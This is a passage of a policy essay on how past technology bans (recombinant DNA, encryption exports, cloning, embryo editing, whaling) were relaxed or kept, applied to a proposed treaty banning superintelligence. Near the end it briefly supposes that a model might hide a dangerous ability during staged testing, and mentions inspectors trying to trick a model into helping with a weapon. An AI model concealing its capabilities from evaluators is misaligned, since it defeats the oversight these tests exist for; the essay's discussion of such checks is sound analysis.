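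Donald Fredrickson became director of NIH later that year and had to turn the statement into rules. His 1976 guidelines prohibited a few experiments but allowed most under one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and protective clothing (P4). Riskier experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

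Fredrickson points out that scientists had restricted as hazardous the very experiments that could show whether the hazard was real. The graded rules offered a way to run them. In a P4 laboratory, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. In January 1979 NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* because no such experiment had done any harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

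In his foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the main problem was the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines, which made any proposal to change them look like a violation. The guidelines already allowed amendments, so a power to amend is apparently not enough without a procedure and a timetable.

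It helped that the rules were not law. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because officials could revise them more easily than laws.

The committee that oversaw the guidelines lasted longer than most of its rules. In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to abolish it. Fredrickson kept it and loosened the rules further, and by about 1982 the committee had handed most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions. It then began reviewing experiments in human gene therapy. The case counts against the claim that regulators never give up rules, though it is consistent with the claim that they look for new work.

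### How encryption escaped export controls

Until 1996 the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as a precedent for restricting AI research. The precedent is awkward for anyone who wants a lasting restriction, because the government had abandoned most of the controls by 2000.

The controls depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, because each extra bit doubles the total. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. The following year campaigners used a machine they had built for less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. American companies could therefore see that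 their foreign customers were getting poor protection.

The government retreated in stages:

1. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for police to recover the keys.
2. At the end of 1998 officials dropped that condition for 56-bit products.
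3. In January 2000 they allowed companies to export retail products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.
4. In October 2000 they relaxed the rules further for the European Union and several other allies, because the EU was easing its own controls.

Much of the pressure came from software companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Privacy campaigners objected too, and a federal appeals panel ruled that publishing encryption code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case.

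In 1997 a House committee voted to require police access to encrypted messages inside the United States as well, which would have turned an export control into a domestic one. The proposal never became law. Officials eased the export controls because they were expensive and no longer kept strong encryption away from foreigners, although the FBI still expected encryption to protect criminals.

### Why cloning and heritable editing remain forbidden

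Bans on human reproductive cloning have faced hardly any of this pressure. Demand has always been small, as Sandberg noted, and early evidence of danger was strong. Scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep. The bans have also stayed narrow. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 but let licensed scientists clone embryos for research, and companies in several countries now clone pets.

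More people might want heritable genome editing, since it could spare a family a genetic disease. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The provision covers only one budget year, but Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

Pressure on this ban grew from both sides in 2025. In May, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. In the autumn a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. It reportedly considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates.

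Britain has already narrowed a closely related ban. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and may pass on a fatal disease. Doctors can avoid this by using mitochondria from a donor's egg, but a daughter born this way will pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. Parliament allowed the procedure in 2015 after several scientific reviews and a campaign by patients. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies. American doctors still cannot offer it, because the provision on edited embryos also covers it.

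Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that a meeting like Asilomar could not settle disputes such as the one over heritable gene therapy. The participants in 1975 disagreed about risk, but they wanted the research to continue and finished before a permanent opposition had formed. People who object on moral or religious grounds have little reason to compromise, and a good safety record will not satisfy them. The British exception suggests that Berg's view is too pessimistic when the change is small and the patients are easy to identify. Even so, it required a vote in Parliament, which is how Berg expected such disputes to end.

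### Which pressures would survive

| Restriction | Evidence of safety | Demand | Other countries | Moral objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Grew quickly | Strong | Eased their rules at about the same time | Some | Mostly lifted by 1982 |
| Encryption exports | Played little part | Very strong | Sold the same product | Little | Mostly lifted by 2000 |
| Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Enough for a few patients | Small but well organised | Britain went first | Considerable | Exception made in 2015 |
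| Heritable genome editing | Poor | Small but growing | A few might allow it | Strong | Still forbidden |
| Reproductive cloning | Poor | Very small | Little interest | Strong | Still forbidden |

Five cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially because poor safety, weak demand and moral objection tend to occur together. But the encryption case shows that a government may give up a restriction without evidence that the technology is safe if its own companies are losing business to foreign ones.

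A singleton would not face that pressure, because it has no foreign competitors. It would also have a reason to keep encryption weak, since strong encryption could help people organise against it. Bostrom notes that widespread cryptography may also make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

Patients and companies at home could still campaign for an exception, but their case would be weaker because they could no longer point to a clinic abroad or threaten to move there. Moral objections would be unaffected, while evidence of safety would be available only if the authority let someone collect it.

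These are examples of the outside checks that Bostrom thinks a bad singleton would lack. Besides competition, emigration and foreign inventions, he mentions intervention by other states and the example of a more successful society, which may inspire reform or revolution. Several of these checks have affected mitochondrial donation. Australia legalised it in 2022, after Britain had, and in 2016 a New York doctor announced that he had avoided the American rules by treating a patient in Mexico. Neither could happen under a singleton that enforced one rule everywhere.

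He replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies and regions. One region might allow mitochondrial donation while another waited for the results. This would work well for technologies whose failures stay local, but not for the weapons that justified the ban, because a region that experimented with a self-replicating weapon would put everyone at risk. Regional differences could therefore correct a ban that had spread to ordinary medicine, but not a mistake about its original target. The authority could also cancel these differences after an alarm, when they would be most useful.

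Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* describes a slower danger, that a world government could become harder to reform as it ages. Old software becomes harder to change because programmers keep adding features that depend on one another, and legal codes seem to age in the same way. Competitors eventually replace a failing company or program, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. Hanson wonders whether a very simple system of separate parts could avoid this problem. The draft treaty on superintelligence fits that description poorly, because its limits on training, chips and research all support one another, and an official who relaxed one would have to reconsider the rest.

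### Rules that could keep a ban narrow

If outside pressure disappears, the authority's own constitution has to do more to limit a ban. One option is a *closed list* of banned classes, which would stop officials from adding technologies on their own. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a partial precedent, because it has a separate protocol for each class of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and no country is bound by a new protocol until it consents. Under a singleton, a two-thirds vote of a world parliament might replace that consent. Adding a newly invented kind of weapon to a closed list could take too long. The list would also do little to keep a ban from expanding if officials could still restrict any technology that enables a listed class.

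Putting the burden of proof on the regulator would prevent bans based on vague suspicion. The draft treaty does the opposite, because it presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The United States put a heavy burden on the regulator in its 1976 law on toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. Congress weakened the requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the last type of asbestos still in use. Asbestos kills people gradually, so the delay was terrible but not fatal to civilisation, whereas a similar delay with an engineered plague might be. It would make more sense to put a light burden on regulators for a ban's original target and a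 heavy one for every extension.

With an expiry date, officials must justify a restriction again to keep it, even if its opponents have not organised. This has worked as intended at least once. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. But Congress has repeatedly renewed the one-year provision on edited embryos, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended its original 25-year term indefinitely in 1995.

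A date can also apply to the whole institution. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if the first project to build human-level AI turns into a world government. It recommends an interim arrangement that members must renegotiate after some years, and cites Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964. Intelsat's members did renegotiate and reduced the American share of the votes, but the new agreement took effect about three years late, and the interim one stayed in force until then. For a catastrophic weapon, keeping the interim rules in force seems better than letting the ban lapse by accident, though an authority that liked those rules could keep them by never finishing the negotiations.

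Expiry dates have the opposite effect when they apply to permissions. Under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a local committee could approve an experiment with dangerous germs for at most three years, after which the scientist would have to apply again. If the committee were slow to decide, the work would stop by default.

An independent appeal body would stop the authority from judging its own case. The draft treaty has no such body. Its Executive Council both sets policy and settles disputes, and only governments can raise a dispute. Courts have sometimes overruled regulators, as the encryption ruling shows, but judges may be reluctant to do so when the stakes are enormous. In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge agreed, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour could contribute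 to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Judges on a world court would face the same fear in every appeal about a banned weapon, so the court would probably be most useful in disputes over ordinary research near the boundary of the ban.

*Licensed research sites* would let a few scientists study a forbidden technology, so that the authority kept the expertise to recognise it and the evidence to reconsider the ban. Smallpox is the best precedent. Only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, may keep the live virus, and a committee of the World Health Organization reviews their research. Scientists used the American stock to test a drug that the FDA approved in 2018. But research sites can have accidents. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox, almost certainly caught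 from a laboratory in her building, and governments then moved quickly to reduce the number of sites. If the technology is a weapon, a licensed site would also give the authority sole possession of it, which is worrying if nobody else can restrain the authority.

Written conditions for lifting a ban would stop officials from inventing a new objection whenever somebody met the old one. The clearest precedent for such shifting objections is the ban on commercial whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling and promised to assess whale stocks and consider new catch limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting those limits, which the commission accepted in 1994 but has never used to reopen commercial whaling. By then many members opposed whaling on principle. Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in 2019, but nobody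 could leave a sole world authority in this way.

### Whether anyone could meet the conditions for superintelligence

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for ending their ban on superintelligence:

1. Researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.
2. Experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence.
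3. Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
4. A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. The paper leaves the details open, and the treaty's articles on revision and duration do not mention the conditions. The treaty's governing council would hold a review conference every three years, but the treaty has no end date, and every council member must consent to any change. Scher and colleagues count this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But one government could also keep the ban in place after all the others thought the conditions had been met.

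The controls against misuse are the easiest condition to check, since inspectors could try to steal a model or trick it into helping with a weapon. The authority decides when to create the monitored project, so it could delay lifting the ban by not creating one. Expert agreement is harder to judge. The Asilomar vote counted as a consensus despite a few dissenters, but the treaty would forbid much of the research that produces experts in advanced AI, so after twenty years the remaining experts might be mostly people who had built their careers on the ban.

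The record of solving alignment problems is subject to the circularity that Fredrickson described. Researchers could study old models and small new ones, but success with those would be only indirect evidence about a far more capable system. Many trials without a failure would be direct evidence of safety. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident. Three hundred million would put the risk of each below about one in 100 million, but nobody can run even a hundred trials of superintelligence if the first failure might kill everyone.

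NIH relaxed its rules in 1979 with far less evidence than this because it could do so gradually. An authority might try the same with AI by raising the training limit tenfold, testing whether the alignment methods still worked, and raising it again only if they did. Each step would depend on evidence from systems only slightly weaker than the next ones. This could make the conditions achievable in practice, but it would not prove the final step safe, since a dangerous ability might appear suddenly or a model might hide it.

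So the conditions could be met only if the standard of evidence were lower than proof, and the draft does not set that standard. The right standard depends partly on values. Barnett cites Bostrom's earlier argument that a utilitarian could accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. An authority that accepted this argument would almost never have reason to lift the ban. Barnett objects that the argument treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that civilisation would be just as valuable after such a long delay. An authority accountable to voters, some of them waiting for a cure, would probably accept weaker evidence.
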